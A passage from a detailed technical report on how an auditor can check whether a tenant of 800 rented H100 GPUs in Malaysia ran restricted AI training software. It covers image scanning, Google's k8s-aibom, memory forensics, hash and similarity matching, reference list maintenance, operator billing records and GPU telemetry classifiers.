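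The auditor can also generate new bills from the stored images, but the results depend on which files the scanner reads. Cisco's open-source scanner extracts an image's application folder if it has one, and otherwise reads the installed Python packages. Judging by that description, if an image has a small script in the application folder and the restricted package installed elsewhere, the bill could omit the package. AIROM (2026), another open-source scanner, gives the file and line behind every entry, so the tenant's engineers can check and dispute it. Its developers call it "early but real". For an audit of one named program, a hash search of every image layer is more thorough than either scanner, and the bills are most useful for deciding which images to open first.

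### Google's k8s-aibom

Bills made from stored images list what someone packaged, which may differ from what the servers are running. On 13 July 2026, Google released k8s-aibom, a tool for identifying what is running. Google's announcement, *Securing the AI supply chain on GKE* (Messenger, 2026), presents it as a way for companies to find AI programs that their own developers started without registering them. The tool works on Kubernetes, the widely used open-source system that starts containers across a group of servers, called a cluster, and restarts containers that fail.

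An engineer who wants to run something on Kubernetes submits a definition, which names an image and can include settings and command-line arguments. k8s-aibom reads several types of definition:

- Deployments, which keep a set number of copies of a program running
- StatefulSets, which do the same for programs that need fixed names and their own storage
- DaemonSets, which put one copy on each server
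- Jobs, which run until they finish, as a training run does
- KServe resources, which describe a model service

The tool compares the image names, environment variables (settings passed to a program when it starts) and arguments with known patterns. The patterns cover serving programs such as vLLM, Triton and Ollama, as well as agent frameworks, databases and distributed training jobs. The tool then writes a machine-learning bill of materials (ML-BOM) in CycloneDX format, attaches it to a record inside the cluster, and can send copies to outside storage or a web address. The tenant's cluster administrator has to install the tool, but it needs no special privileges on the servers and no changes to anyone's programs.

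#### What the grades mean

Each entry gets one of three grades. "Declared" means someone wrote the item into the definition, for example with an argument that names Meta's Llama 2 model. "Inferred" means the tool derived it from a pattern, such as an image name beginning with "vllm/". "Unresolved" means the tool detected AI activity but could not identify the exact model, weights or version.

Suppose the tenant in Malaysia starts a service from the public vLLM image, with an argument naming Llama 2. The bill would list the model as declared and vLLM as inferred. If the tenant also starts a training job from an internal image named "research-base", the bill might include an unresolved entry if something else in the job's definition partially matches a pattern, and would have no entry if nothing matches. The standard patterns are unlikely to cover the software company's program because it is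 proprietary, but the auditor could add a pattern for it because the scanning tool's code is open.

Messenger says a declared entry represents "clear human intent", which is reasonable when a company is checking on its own staff. In an audit where the tenant may have something to hide, declared entries are only as reliable as the tenant is honest. An argument can name one model while the folder it points to contains another. Inferred entries have a similar weakness, since the tenant also chooses the image names. They can also fail without any deception, because companies often copy public images into a private registry. This puts a new prefix on the name, and a pattern as strict as Google's example would no longer match. The auditor should probably start with the unresolved entries, then look at the definitions that produced no entry.

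A Deployment's definition also doesn't prove that the software ran, because Kubernetes keeps the Deployment on file even when its number of copies is zero or the program crashes every time it starts. To prove a run, the auditor would need the container's status and logs as well as the bill.

#### Whether the record is audit-grade

Google claims that k8s-aibom produces "audit-grade" evidence, mainly because of how it stores the bills. The tool saves each bill to Google's cloud storage on the condition that no file of that name already exists. Its account can create files there, and Messenger says that no other account may write them. A rogue program in the cluster therefore shouldn't be able to replace last month's bill with a cleaner one.

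Messenger goes further and calls the stored bill "cryptographically immutable". But the bill is protected by a condition on writes, which isn't cryptography and doesn't bind the owner of the storage. The owner can normally delete a file or give another account the right to write. In the audit, the tenant probably owns the storage. A retention lock would solve this by stopping everyone from deleting a file before a set date. The auditor could also have the tool send each bill to an address outside the tenant's control as soon as the bill is written.

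Even perfect storage protects a bill only from later changes. The tool can report only what it reads from the cluster's control system, which the tenant administers. k8s-aibom has no record of the time before someone installed it or of any period when it was switched off. The audit question covers 1 March to 31 August, so a tenant who installed it on the day of its release would have no bills for more than four months of that time. Google also points out that identical inputs always give identical bills, so an auditor who saves the cluster's definitions can rerun the tool to confirm that nobody edited the output. But if the definitions were misleading, the second bill will be misleading in the same way.

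Mitchell (2026) reports in *Google open-sources k8s-aibom for live AI workload audits* that Google presents the tool as a complement to other inventories, not a replacement. An auditor can't rely on it alone, because the software can run or be stored outside the Kubernetes cluster. Many training teams start jobs with Slurm, a scheduler from scientific computing, or by logging in to a server and running a command. Build servers, engineers' workstations, shared storage and backups may also hold copies that aren't listed in any Kubernetes definition.

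### Running programs

To see what the servers are running, the auditor needs the tenant to provide an administrator login for each one. The operating system can list the live processes, the commands that started them, their open files and the compiled libraries they have loaded. Nvidia's tools list the processes using each chip. If someone deletes a program while it is running, Linux usually keeps the file readable until the program stops, so a live process can still prove both that the software was on the machine and that it ran.

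Training software is harder to identify this way, because much of it is Python code. The process list may show only the Python interpreter and the name of a script, while the package that matters sits inside the interpreter's memory. Researchers at Georgia Tech and elsewhere have developed ways to get it out. Oygenblik, Yagemann and colleagues (2024), in *AI Psychiatry*, recovered 30 models from copies of main memory and GPU memory, and got all of them working again in a new process. (A GPU is the type of chip that does most AI computing; the H100 is one.)

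Their later tool, ZEN, also recovers the code. *Achieving Zen* (Oygenblik, Dermendzhiev and colleagues, 2026) describes how it rebuilds the functions and classes held in memory, selects those connected to the model's layers, and compares the result with a library of known models. In a drone's image-recognition system, for example, ZEN recovered 59,054 functions and narrowed them to the 342 that belonged to the model. In tests on 21 models, it matched each one to the public model it was based on, including models that developers had customised by up to 83.3%.

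ZEN is meant to identify models, but the 59,054 functions come from the whole system. A licence auditor could compare all of them with the software company's code, although nobody seems to have tested ZEN for that. One server would probably be enough to identify the program in a large training run, since the servers usually run the same code on different shares of the work. The perfect score also depends on three conditions that Oygenblik and colleagues assume: an untampered memory copy, a Python system built on common frameworks, and no hardware encryption of memory. Such encryption would hide the contents from the operator and from most capture tools.

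### Residue and how long it lasts

If the program has stopped, the auditor can only search for the traces it left. This table shows how long each trace typically lasts, but the tenant or the operator sets most of these lifetimes.

| Source | How long it lasts | What it can support |
|---|---|---|
| Image layers | On a server, until space runs short; in a registry, until someone deletes every image that uses the layer | Presence |
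| Package caches | Until someone clears them, which image builders often do to save space | Presence, now or in the past |
| Download logs | Weeks or months | Arrival of a copy on a known date |
| Job logs | Weeks to years | A run; names of users and projects may help to show whether it was authorised |
| Checkpoints | Days or weeks for most; years for the final one | A training run, though perhaps on other machines |
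| Backups | A month to several years | Whatever they contain, as of a known date |
| GPU memory | Normally gone once the program stops | A run that is still going on |

A series of checkpoints saved every two hours for nine days is strong evidence that somebody trained a model, but the files may have come from another data centre. They identify the training program only if it saves in a distinctive format. Checkpoints are best read alongside the job logs, which should show a job writing to that folder at those times.

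#### Dating a trace

A file's date is weak evidence, because copying can reset it and some build tools give every file the same fixed date so that repeated builds are identical. Dates recorded by another party are stronger. For example, if the package is missing from the operator's 1 May backup of the tenant's storage but present in the 1 June backup, a copy arrived between those dates, unless someone moved it from storage that the backups don't cover. The registry's upload log might narrow the range to a day.

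#### What local serving tools leave behind

The most detailed measurements come from small serving programs. Murtuza ran the same ten prompts through Ollama, LM Studio and llama.cpp, each on Windows and on Linux, then shut the machines down normally and searched the disks. LM Studio had saved every prompt and answer, with times and model names. Ollama had saved every prompt typed at its command line, but not the answers, and its history file contained no requests from other programs. llama.cpp saved no history of its own, but the system's command history kept the command that started it, including any prompt typed in that command. Prompts typed afterwards left nothing on the disk.

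The same program can therefore leave a full record or almost none, depending on how someone used it. In a data centre, other programs send most of the requests, so an auditor who relied on Ollama's history file would wrongly conclude that nobody had used it. Ollama's server log would be a better source because it can record start times, model loading and incoming requests. LM Studio's server logs also list the addresses of other machines that connected, which could help show whom the tenant was serving and so whether the service was authorised. Murtuza left cloud and multi-tenant servers out of the study and examined containers only partly, so the exact recovery rates probably won't apply to 800 H100s.

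The effects of deletion also vary. Murtuza notes that LM Studio can leave a model's folders behind after a user removes the model. *ORISA*, another forensic project, warns that deleting a conversation inside an app can remove the matching files from the disk, which leaves memory as the main place where traces might still be found.

A serving program can leave readable copies of prompts in memory for as long as it is running. Ibrahim, Ikram and Salama (2026), in *The Illusion of Local Privacy*, put a random code in each prompt to make it recognisable, and found 13 or 14 readable copies in the server's memory after it had answered. After 12 users had taken turns on one server, text from 11 of them was still recoverable, in 110 copies. The program duplicates a prompt several times while preparing it and releases that memory without wiping it. A patch that wiped some of these areas cut the copies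 to 78, but the same number of users remained exposed. Once the server had stopped, the researchers found no copies in the memory they examined.

Such text in memory would prove to an auditor that a serving program had answered requests, and a prompt might name the client. The strongest reason to copy memory on arrival is that a restart would destroy this text. Because the text is private and comes from people who have no part in the dispute, the auditor should agree on search terms with the tenant before opening the copy.

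#### GPU memory

Forensic examiners are interested in GPU memory because AI programs keep so much data there. Bowen, Case and colleagues (2024) argue that investigations will have to include GPUs, which process sensitive data and can also hide malware. Whether anything useful remains after a program stops depends heavily on the make of the chip.

The best-known recent case is LeftoverLocals, a flaw that let one program read what another had left in a GPU's local memory, a small, fast working area in each of the chip's compute units. Sorensen and Khlaaf (2024), in *LeftoverLocals*, tested it with two programs. One filled local memory with a known value, and the other started afterwards and read whatever was there. An AMD Radeon RX 7900 XT, which has 84 compute units with 64 kilobytes of local memory each, leaked about 5.5 megabytes each time. A language model with roughly 33 layers uses local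 memory once per layer, which adds up to about 181 megabytes for one question. That was enough to identify an open model and reconstruct most of its answer.

The tests covered 11 devices from seven manufacturers. The affected ones were:

- AMD: Radeon RX 7900 XT, Radeon RX 6700 XT and the graphics built into the Ryzen 7 5700G
- Apple: iPhone 12 Pro, a third-generation iPad Air and an M2 MacBook Air
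- Qualcomm: two phones, with the Snapdragon 8 Gen 2 and Snapdragon 835

Google separately found the flaw in some chips from Imagination. Sorensen and Khlaaf did not see it on an Nvidia GeForce RTX 4070 or an Intel computer, and Nvidia told them that its devices were unaffected. CERT/CC, a US centre that coordinates warnings about security flaws, also reports that the tests found no sign of it on Nvidia devices. By February 2024 some manufacturers had issued fixes, while AMD was still working on its plans.

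None of these was a data-centre chip, and Nvidia, which makes the H100s in Malaysia, says it is unaffected, though its GPUs have leaked data in the past. *Confidential Computing on Heterogeneous CPU-GPU Systems* (2024) reviews several studies that recovered data from GPU memory after a program had ended, but adds that manufacturers have since patched many of the weaknesses. Any data that does remain is hard to interpret. *Vulnerable GPU Memory Management* (2016), which recovered images from GPUs, notes that the memory keeps no descriptive data about the images in it, and leftover numbers likewise have no date or program name attached.

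LeftoverLocals would be a poor audit tool even on an affected chip. The reading program has to run on the same machine while the audited program is working, because the next task soon overwrites local memory. An auditor with that much access can look at the process list instead, and the tenant almost certainly never agreed to have a security flaw exploited.

### A restricted package in an inherited layer

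Suppose the auditor in Malaysia starts work on 15 September and finds version 4.3 of the restricted package in the image named "research-base". The search also finds it in 31 other images. All 32 images contain the same layer with the same hash, because engineers built the others on top of research-base. The matches therefore come from one installation and are not evidence of widespread use. The package does not appear in any job record.

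The quickest check is whether the match is genuine. Commercial packages often include open-source files that appear in many other products. If only those files match, the error is in the reference list and there is no finding. If the company's own unpublished files also match, a copy is present, and the remaining question is how it got there.

The tenant may have received the base image from someone else. An image normally includes a history of the commands that built each layer, and the registry should have a log of who uploaded it. If a contractor's registry holds an identical layer from January, before the rental began, the tenant probably inherited the package. The package may also have come with another product. The package's installation records can show whether someone requested it by name or the installer added it because something else required it, and the other product's supplier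 can say whether its licence allows redistribution.

An engineer may also have tried the package and then removed it. In that case, a later layer will contain a deletion marker, and programs started from the finished image can't access the package. The auditor should check all 32 images for the marker, since one of them may branch off before the deletion. Even if the marker is present, the engineer may have run the package before removing it.

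The tenant may also have used the package for real training, with the records since lost. Job logs will almost certainly show containers starting from these images every day, because engineers use a base image for nearly everything. The logs prove that the image ran but are very weak evidence that anyone used one package inside it, so the auditor has to check which scripts the jobs started and whether those scripts called the package. Compiled Python files beside the package are also weak evidence of use, because Python's installer normally creates them during installation. Checkpoints in the program's own format would be much better evidence, as would the software company's records if version 4.3 contacts a licence server whenever it starts.

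The missing job record means less if the logs don't cover the whole audit period. If the tenant's scheduler keeps logs for 90 days, they begin on 17 June, and the first 108 days of the 184-day audit period have no job logs. The auditor could report that the package was present on the day of the search and, if the scripts confirm it, that no logged job called it from 17 June to 31 August. For the period before 17 June, the auditor should record the "uncertainty" that the parties agreed on in advance. An operator's backup from 30 May, if one exists and includes the logs, would extend coverage back to 1 March and reduce the gap to 17 days.

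## Recognising new versions, forks and rebuilt copies

The auditor's search could find version 4.3 in the research-base image because somebody had copied the software company's files unchanged. It could have missed the package if the tenant's engineers had edited or rebuilt it, and might not have recognised a version 4.7 released after the auditor drew up the reference list. Looser matching can catch such versions, but it also picks up programs that the tenant is free to use.

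### Exact hashes

SHA-256 reduces a file of any size to a 256-bit hash. Changing one character in the file changes about half of those bits, so an auditor who sees two different hashes can't tell whether the files are nearly identical or have nothing in common. Different files practically never share a hash by accident. Misleading matches usually come from files that the restricted software has in common with other software, such as open-source code and the empty `__init__.py` files in many Python packages. The auditor should take these off the reference list before the search.

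A hash identifies a single file, so one version of a program can have several hashes. The developers of the open-source serving program vLLM published version 0.27.1 as three downloads (the source code and builds for two kinds of processor), each with its own SHA-256 value. After installation, the download may remain only in a package cache, so the reference list needs a hash for every file inside the download. Those hashes also stay useful for longer. Version 0.25.1 of vLLM fixed only two bugs, which changed the hash of the download but probably left most of the files inside it unchanged.

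Rebuilding a program can change its compiled files even if the source code stays the same, because these files may record the build date, folder names or compiler version. Companies often rebuild open-source programs. IBM's *ppc64le/linux/*, a package index for its Power processors, lists two builds of vLLM 0.24.0. Intel's *vLLM* page dates the company's own container of version 0.21.0 to 26 June 2026, six weeks after the original release. An auditor with only the original project's hashes would probably fail to recognise the compiled files in either company's builds.

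### Package names and versions

A search by package name and version takes seconds and still works after a rebuild or a small edit. It can fail when someone renames the package, often for an innocent reason. Ecosyste.ms' *awesome-llama*, a catalogue page for open-source projects, links 36 packages to vLLM's code, including "wxy-test" and "personal-test-vllm-tpu". Another, "vllm-fixed", has the version number 1.0.0, although vLLM had only reached 0.32.0. The search also returns false matches such as "vllm-musa", which is an add-on for another make of chip, not a copy of vLLM.

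An accuracy figure for identifying software by name would mean little, because accuracy depends on whether anyone had a reason to change the name. Names help an auditor decide which packages to open first, but the auditor shouldn't report a name match as a finding.

### Overlap of file hashes

Comparing all the files in two packages is more robust, because renaming or moving a file doesn't change its hash. The Jaccard index measures the overlap:

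J = files in common / all distinct files

Suppose the old version of a program has 2,000 files. The new version keeps 1,700 of them, changes 300 and adds 50. Each changed file counts twice, once for each version, so there are 1,700 + 300 + 300 + 50 = 2,350 distinct files. The Jaccard index, the share of distinct files that appear in both versions, is 1,700/2,350, or about 0.72. An auditor who had only the old version would have good reason to look closely at the new one. With thousands of packages to screen, the auditor could use MinHash, which estimates the index from short summaries. *When Similarity Digest Meets Vector Management System* (2021) includes MinHash in its survey of similarity methods.

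The index falls close to zero when a package is part of something much larger. If a container image has 60,000 files, including all 2,000 of the program's, the index is 2,000/60,000, or about 0.03. *Approximate Matching*, a NIST terminology guide by Breitinger, Guttman and colleagues, therefore distinguishes objects that resemble each other from objects contained in another object. For an image, the auditor should calculate the share of the reference files that it contains, which here is 100%.

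#### When the restricted program is a fork

A fork is a separately developed copy of a program's source code. Suppose a company takes a permitted open-source program with 2,000 files, changes 40 of them, and restricts the result. The two programs share 1,960 files and have 1,960 + 40 + 40 = 2,040 distinct files between them, so the index is 1,960 / 2,040, or about 0.96, much higher than the 0.72 between two versions of the same program. An auditor who sets the threshold low enough to catch the fork's next version would also flag everyone who uses the open-source original.

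Only the 40 changed files can distinguish the restricted fork from the permitted program, so the auditor should search for them and report how many are present. Finding 38 of the 40 is strong evidence of the restricted fork. Finding the other 1,960 files but none of the 40 suggests the permitted program, provided the list includes the fork's latest version. Finding only 3 is harder to interpret, because the company may have given those changes back to the open-source project, or developers of another fork may have copied them. The auditor therefore has to check the 40 files against the whole public history of the original program, not just the version the company started from. Checking every other fork may be impossible. According to Ecosyste.ms, vLLM had 23,801 forks in October 2026, though many are probably personal copies with few or no changes.

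The 40 files are also likely the ones the company's engineers edit most often, so half of them might have new hashes by the fork's next release.

### Similarity hashing

A similarity hash gives similar values for similar files, so it can recognise an edited file where SHA-256 can't. *Combining AI and AM* (2022) describes one of the best-known methods, ssdeep, which cuts a file into pieces at points that depend on the content, calculates a short hash for each piece, and joins the results. Comparing two files gives a score from 0 (not similar) to 100 (very similar). Because the content determines the cuts, inserting a line at the top of a file changes only the pieces nearby.

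TLSH, another method, measures the distance between files, so a low number means they are alike. *BCD* (2021), which compared four methods, reports that TLSH's false positives increase significantly past a distance of 100, and that it works only on data longer than 50 bytes. *BCD* also warns that a few well-placed changes can completely change a file's ssdeep value while most of its content stays the same. False matches often come from text that developers copy between projects, such as licence notices and standard settings.

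Similarity hashing can be very inaccurate in tests. *Lempel-Ziv Jaccard Distance, an Effective Alternative to Ssdeep and Sdhash* (2017) tested several methods on sorting programs into classes. On two Android malware data sets, the sdhash method was right 5.8% and 8.3% of the time, compared with 5% for random guessing. The paper was promoting a rival method, and compiled programs are a hard test because a small edit to the source can change bytes throughout the compiled file. Python source is easier to compare because an edit usually changes one place. For the fork, similarity hashing is a sensible way to find edited versions of the 40 distinguishing files, but a person should read each pair before counting it as a match.

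### Comparing compiled code

Training software is often written mostly in Python, but the parts that run on the chips are compiled. To recognise these parts after a rebuild, researchers compare functions, the small units of code that make up a program. Most recent tools convert each function into a list of numbers and rank possible matches by how close their numbers are.

*A Large Scale Study of AI-based Binary Function Similarity Detection Techniques* (Shi, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested nine tools on more than 7 million functions from ordinary C and C++ projects, such as SQLite, built with 320 combinations of settings. For each of 1,000 functions, a tool had to find the same function from a different build among 10,000 candidates. The table shows how often five of the tools ranked the right function first in builds where the compiler could copy one function's code into another, a common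 optimisation called inlining.

| Tool | Only the optimisation level differs | Any build setting may differ | Any setting, with 100,000 candidates |
|---|---|---|---|
| DEJINA | 89.1% | 84.7% | 77.8% |
| HermesSim | 88.3% | 81.4% | 75.0% |
| GMN | 58.2% | 42.2% | 28.6% |
| Gemini | 39.2% | 12.3% | 9.7% |
| SAFE | 16.2% | 3.7% | 2.5% |

The choice of tool matters a great deal, but even the best tools did worse with more candidates, and a search of a whole cluster could involve millions. When two builds differed only in optimisation level, more than 80% of the misses by DEJINA and HermesSim involved functions into which the compiler had copied different code in each build. None of the projects was code for AI chips, so the rates for a training program could be quite different.

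Any of these tools will rank some function first even if the restricted one isn't there, so someone has to check the results. Shi and colleagues had three experts examine more than 10,000 candidates to establish the right answers for a second test, on 54 functions with known security flaws. This took over 300 hours. An auditor would have to choose a few distinctive functions and skip the short ones, which look alike in many programs. Shi and colleagues left out functions with fewer than five basic blocks (stretches of code without a branch).

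Compiler differences also affect comparisons of which functions call each other. *Towards an Oracle for Binary Decomposition Under Compilation Variance* (2025) found that one measure of this similarity fell to 0.62, and a related one to 0.56, when the same source was compiled with different compilers at very different optimisation levels. *ReGraph* (2025) reduced such differences by translating compiled code into a common form and optimising it again. BinDiff, a widely used comparison tool, then scored matching functions 74% higher on average. Higher scores help an auditor only if the scores of unrelated functions don't rise as well.

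#### Finding whole components

Software composition analysis applies these ideas to whole components. Companies use it to find open-source code in their products, partly to check that they comply with its licences. *BinaryAI* (2024) tested one such tool on 150 compiled programs containing 1,045 known components. The tool detected 64.98% of the components, and 85.84% of its identifications were correct. A commercial product detected 59.81%, and 73.36% of its identifications were correct.

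BinaryAI missed 366 components, and in 312 of those cases the program used only a small part of the component. Such a tool could also miss a few functions that a tenant copied from the software company's program, so an auditor shouldn't treat the absence of a match as proof that no code was copied.

### Matching by behaviour

All of these methods look for copied code. *EXHIB* (2026), a set of tests for function-comparison tools, treats recompiling the same source as fundamentally different from writing new source that does the same thing. A tool that recognises rebuilds well may therefore miss a rewrite. To recognise a rewrite, the auditor can run the program on a test machine and compare its outputs, error messages and file formats with those of the company's copy.

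Comparing how programs behave still works after renaming and recompiling, and sometimes after a complete rewrite, but it can match any program that does the same job. For example, two unrelated serving programs that load the same weights should give nearly the same answers. Oddities are better evidence, such as an unusual checkpoint layout, a misspelt error message or a bug found in only one version of the restricted software. Even these can mislead, because a competitor may have copied the checkpoint layout so that customers could switch.

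Research tools such as BLEX and IMF automate the comparison by running pieces of a program in a simulated environment. *BinCoFer* (2025) considers them too dependent on the type of processor to be very practical. Shi and colleagues left such tools out of their study because, although they tend to be accurate, they are hard to use on a large scale. An auditor would do better to use behaviour to check one suspicious package than to search 100 servers. (Telemetry also reflects behaviour, but it is more useful for classifying a workload than for identifying a program.)

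### How quickly a reference list ages

vLLM isn't restricted, but its public history shows how much work a reference list can require. The release list of vLLM (2026) has 28 releases in the 12 months to 15 May 2026, or one every 13 days. If an auditor had frozen a list on 1 March, when the tenant's rental in Malaysia began, it would have lacked ten releases by 15 May.

The changes between releases can be large. Version 0.20.0 of vLLM included 752 commits, or recorded changes to the code, from 320 contributors. *Keeping vLLM Production Quality* (Luu, 2026) reports that the project merged 1,918 commits in June 2026 and that each release now comes as seven installable packages and eleven container images. At 18 per release, 28 releases a year would produce about 500 packages and images to list. Users can also install code from between releases, as vLLM's *nightly builds* page describes storage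 for packages built from individual commits.

In the earlier example, the new version kept 85% of the old files. If each later release also replaced a random 15% of the surviving files and added 50 new ones, about 887 of the original 2,000 would remain after five releases, and the Jaccard index would be about 0.26. At vLLM's pace, five releases would take 65 days. In practice, overlap would probably fall more slowly, since engineers tend to edit the same files repeatedly.

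Other search features also go out of date. A recent release of vLLM deprecated an old command for starting the server and removed ten model architectures. An auditor going through job records needs to search for both the old command and the new one.

Old versions have to stay on the list because users don't install every release. One project's history, on GitLab's *Tags* page, goes from vLLM 0.13.0 in December 2025 straight to 0.19.0 in April 2026. The project presumably used the older version for months while nine newer ones came out.

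### Keeping the list current

The developer is the best source of new entries. In a licence dispute, the developer has good reason to deposit every release with the auditor on the day it comes out, including patches and builds made for single customers. It can deposit only hashes of its files and keep the source code private, but to investigate edited copies, the auditor will need the code or a neutral expert who can read it. Under a treaty, the developer may be the party under inspection and have a reason to leave builds out. Inspectors could then compare the deposits with any copies they find elsewhere.

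The developer should sign each deposit, because a package index may not show who built a file. The Python Package Index, for example, has no provenance record for the files of vLLM 0.33.0. The auditor should also check deposits against public code, since the company could list an open-source file as its own, by mistake or on purpose, and cause a false match on a machine that doesn't hold the restricted software. The deposits can also supply approved values for attestation.

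#### Version families

Grouping releases into families makes it less of a problem if a release is missing from the auditor's list. The auditor could pick out the files that appear in at least five of the company's seven versions (4.0 to 4.6) and in no public program. If a package on the tenant's servers contains most of these files but matches no listed version, it is probably an unlisted version or a modified copy.

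The auditor can test this before the visit by removing version 4.6 from the list and checking whether the remaining entries still identify it. A second test, on the open-source programs the company built on, would show how often the family produces false matches. The parties can also use the results to define "a modified copy" in the audit question. They might agree, for instance, that ten unchanged files from the family are enough, and that a neutral expert will decide any case with fewer.

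#### Retesting and expiry

When the company deposits another version, the auditor should compare it with the evidence from earlier searches. This is easy if the auditor kept a hash of every file on the servers, but a tool that reports only matches doesn't keep the other hashes. Anyone with a full list of hashes could compare it with public packages and learn which ones the tenant uses. To prevent this, the parties could seal the list with the disk copies and open it together when a new version arrives. Retesting can also help the tenant, since a finding should be withdrawn if the matching file later turns out to be open source.

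Every audit report should give the date up to which the list is complete. For the Malaysian audit, it might read: "This list covers versions 4.0 to 4.6 and all builds that the company deposited by 14 September 2026." A confirmed match doesn't expire on that date, but a clean result doesn't cover later versions. For a program that changes as quickly as vLLM, a list more than two weeks old may lack a release. A list up to a month old might be reasonable for a program with a few releases a year, though a developer who releases an urgent patch should notify the auditor at once.

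### When to name a function instead

Even a perfectly maintained list can stop being useful if the open-source project adopts most of the fork's changes. If it adopts 35 of 40, only five files still distinguish the restricted program from the permitted one, and an engineer could rewrite those without much effort.

Whether a restriction should name a program or a function depends on its purpose. A software company's licence can name the program and its modified copies, because copyright generally covers the code, not what the code does. A limit on training can't rely on names, because the tenant could switch programs. A restriction should name a function when a substitute program would defeat its purpose and people can write or obtain substitutes faster than the auditor can list them.

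The list would still be useful under such a restriction. An agreement could prohibit any training run above a set number of operations and include an annex of programs that can carry out runs of that size. Finding one of these programs wouldn't prove a violation, but inspectors would know which machines' job records to read first. If the annex were out of date, inspectors would lose time, but the limit would still apply to programs missing from it.

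## Using operator records and hardware telemetry

To check a restriction on a function, such as training above a set size, an auditor needs evidence of what the machines did. The same evidence is needed in a licence dispute when a search has found the files but no sign that anyone ran them. Operators already have some of it in their business records. Telemetry, meaning measurements of a machine's behaviour such as its power draw and memory use, can provide more. Tenants may object less to either source than to a search, since neither requires anyone to open their files.

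### Records the operator already holds

The proposal to use cloud companies' own records in this way goes back to Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024), in *Governing Through the Cloud*. They want operators to act as intermediaries between governments and AI developers, much as banks already check their customers for money laundering. Operators would secure the machines, keep records of how customers use them, verify what customers claim, and in some cases cut off those who break the rules. Heim and colleagues argue that operators mostly have the information already to establish two things about a workload: its type, such as large-scale training or inference, and the amount of computation it consumed. (Inference is the field's word for running a trained model, which is what serving software does.)

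The amount is the easier of the two, because operators usually charge by the chip and the hour. Billing records therefore give a ceiling:

operations ≤ chips × peak operations per second per chip × seconds

At the theoretical peak for eight-bit numbers, the 800 H100s in Malaysia could perform about 2.5 × 10^25 operations between 1 March and 31 August, a quarter of the 10^26 threshold in the old US control on model weights. The rental contract alone therefore shows that the tenant can't have trained a model above that threshold on these machines in that time, whichever program it used. The nine-day job on 512 chips could have used at most about 7.9 × 10^23 operations, and probably used far fewer because chips spend part of their time waiting for data and for each other. A small bill limits how much computing a tenant could have done, but a large bill doesn't show that the tenant did much,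 since a tenant who rents by the month pays the same for idle chips.

The auditor has to combine several records to identify the type of workload. On a managed service, the operator's scheduler records how many chips each job held and for how long. A job that takes 512 chips at once and releases them together nine days later looks like training. A deployed model more often runs as many small copies, which the scheduler adds and removes as demand changes. But a scientific simulation, or a large inference job that processes an archive of documents, can use chips in the same pattern as a training run.

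Network volumes help to separate these cases. Training on many servers produces heavy, regular traffic between them, little of which leaves the building. A public service receives small requests from many outside addresses, and more of them when its customers are awake. A very large model can also produce traffic between servers while it answers questions, because it can span several of them. The operator needs readings from the switches inside the cluster to see traffic between servers, since the meter on its internet connection doesn't record it.

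Records of image downloads come closest to identifying a program. If a tenant downloads its container images from the operator's registry, the log records each image's name and the time of the download. But the tenant in Malaysia could just as easily use its own registry, and the operator would then see only an encrypted transfer, with its size and source address. A 20-gigabyte transfer could be an image, a data set or a checkpoint.

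Account records identify the customer and who pays, which helps auditors judge whether a run was authorised. If the licensed firm paid for the servers, the tenant may well be its contractor. Heim and colleagues expect that records linking usage to real people and companies will also help investigations after an incident.

They call all this "likely" feasible but did not build a classifier to test it. They list resistance to evasion among the unsolved problems, and accept that an operator can't check finer details, such as the data a customer trained on, without access to the customer's code and data. Their proposal was also about the largest AI developers, whose jobs stand out, whereas a job that keeps 512 chips busy for nine days looks like what many other tenants run.

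### What an outside scan can show

An auditor can collect some evidence without the operator's help. Some developers leave a model service reachable from the internet, and many serving programs reply to a standard request with the names of the models they have loaded. An auditor who knows which addresses the tenant uses can send that request to each one. A reply shows that a serving program was running there on that date, unless the address only relays requests to machines elsewhere. A missing reply is only weak evidence that no program was running, because companies commonly put such services behind a login or a firewall.

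A model's answers may also reveal what hardware and software produced them. *Hardware and Software Platform Inference* introduces a method for identifying the type of GPU and the software stack from a model's inputs and outputs alone. It is meant for buyers who can't otherwise check that a model runs on the hardware they are paying for. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (Monfared, Ganji and colleagues, 2026) cites research that suggests how this can work. A chip makes small rounding errors that depend on details such as the order in which it adds numbers, and the pattern of errors is stable across chips of the same model. The pattern can't distinguish one H100 from another, so an auditor couldn't use it to determine which data centre the answers came from.

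A scan would be of little direct use in the Malaysian case because the disputed program trains models, and training software doesn't normally accept outside requests.

### Nine counters read once a second

*Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) is the most thorough public test of whether telemetry can distinguish training from other work. Rahman works at MIRI, whose draft treaty depends on someone being able to tell large training runs from inference.

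Rahman and Tajdari used nine counters that Nvidia's standard management library reports for any of its GPUs from roughly the past decade:

- how busy the processor is
- how busy the memory is
- how much memory is in use
- power draw
- temperature
- the clock speeds of the processor and the memory (two counters)
- data sent to and received from the rest of the server (two counters)

They read these once a second, which doesn't measurably slow the workload and reveals nothing directly about the model or its data. They did this for 1,404 runs on nine models of Nvidia GPU, from a laptop chip to the B200, for a total of about 117 GPU-hours. Of the runs, 867 were training, and Rahman and Tajdari had disguised 421 of those as something else. Another 352 were inference, and the remaining 185 were idle chips or other work, such as physics simulations, cryptocurrency mining and video rendering.

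Their software cuts each recording into overlapping 30-second windows and calculates 166 features for each. Some are simple averages, and others describe how a reading changes, such as whether the power draw rises and falls in a regular rhythm. A random forest, here a set of 400 decision trees, then classifies the window. Each tree sorts the window by a series of yes-or-no tests on the features, and the forest combines the trees' results. Rahman and Tajdari built the trees from four-fifths of the runs and tested them on the other fifth, then repeated this with a different fifth each time until they had tested every run. They kept all the windows of a run together so that they never tested the trees on part of a run used to build them.

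The classifier was right 98.2% of the time. It detected 98.9% of training (its recall) and wrongly labelled 3.06% of other work as training (its false-positive rate). Its accuracy was almost as high with five-second windows, at 98.15%. Logistic regression, a simpler method that adds up the features with fixed weights, was right only 89.8% of the time, which suggests that the features are most informative in combination.

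Rahman and Tajdari present the 98.2% as the result without disguises, but they calculated it from 1,396 runs, and only 983 of their runs had no disguise. The figure must therefore include disguised training. Because they split the data by run, the classifier had usually seen other runs with the same disguise, so the figure measures performance against disguises it had already encountered. In a separate test that used only ordinary workloads and left out one at a time, the classifier averaged 97.6% on the workload it hadn't seen.

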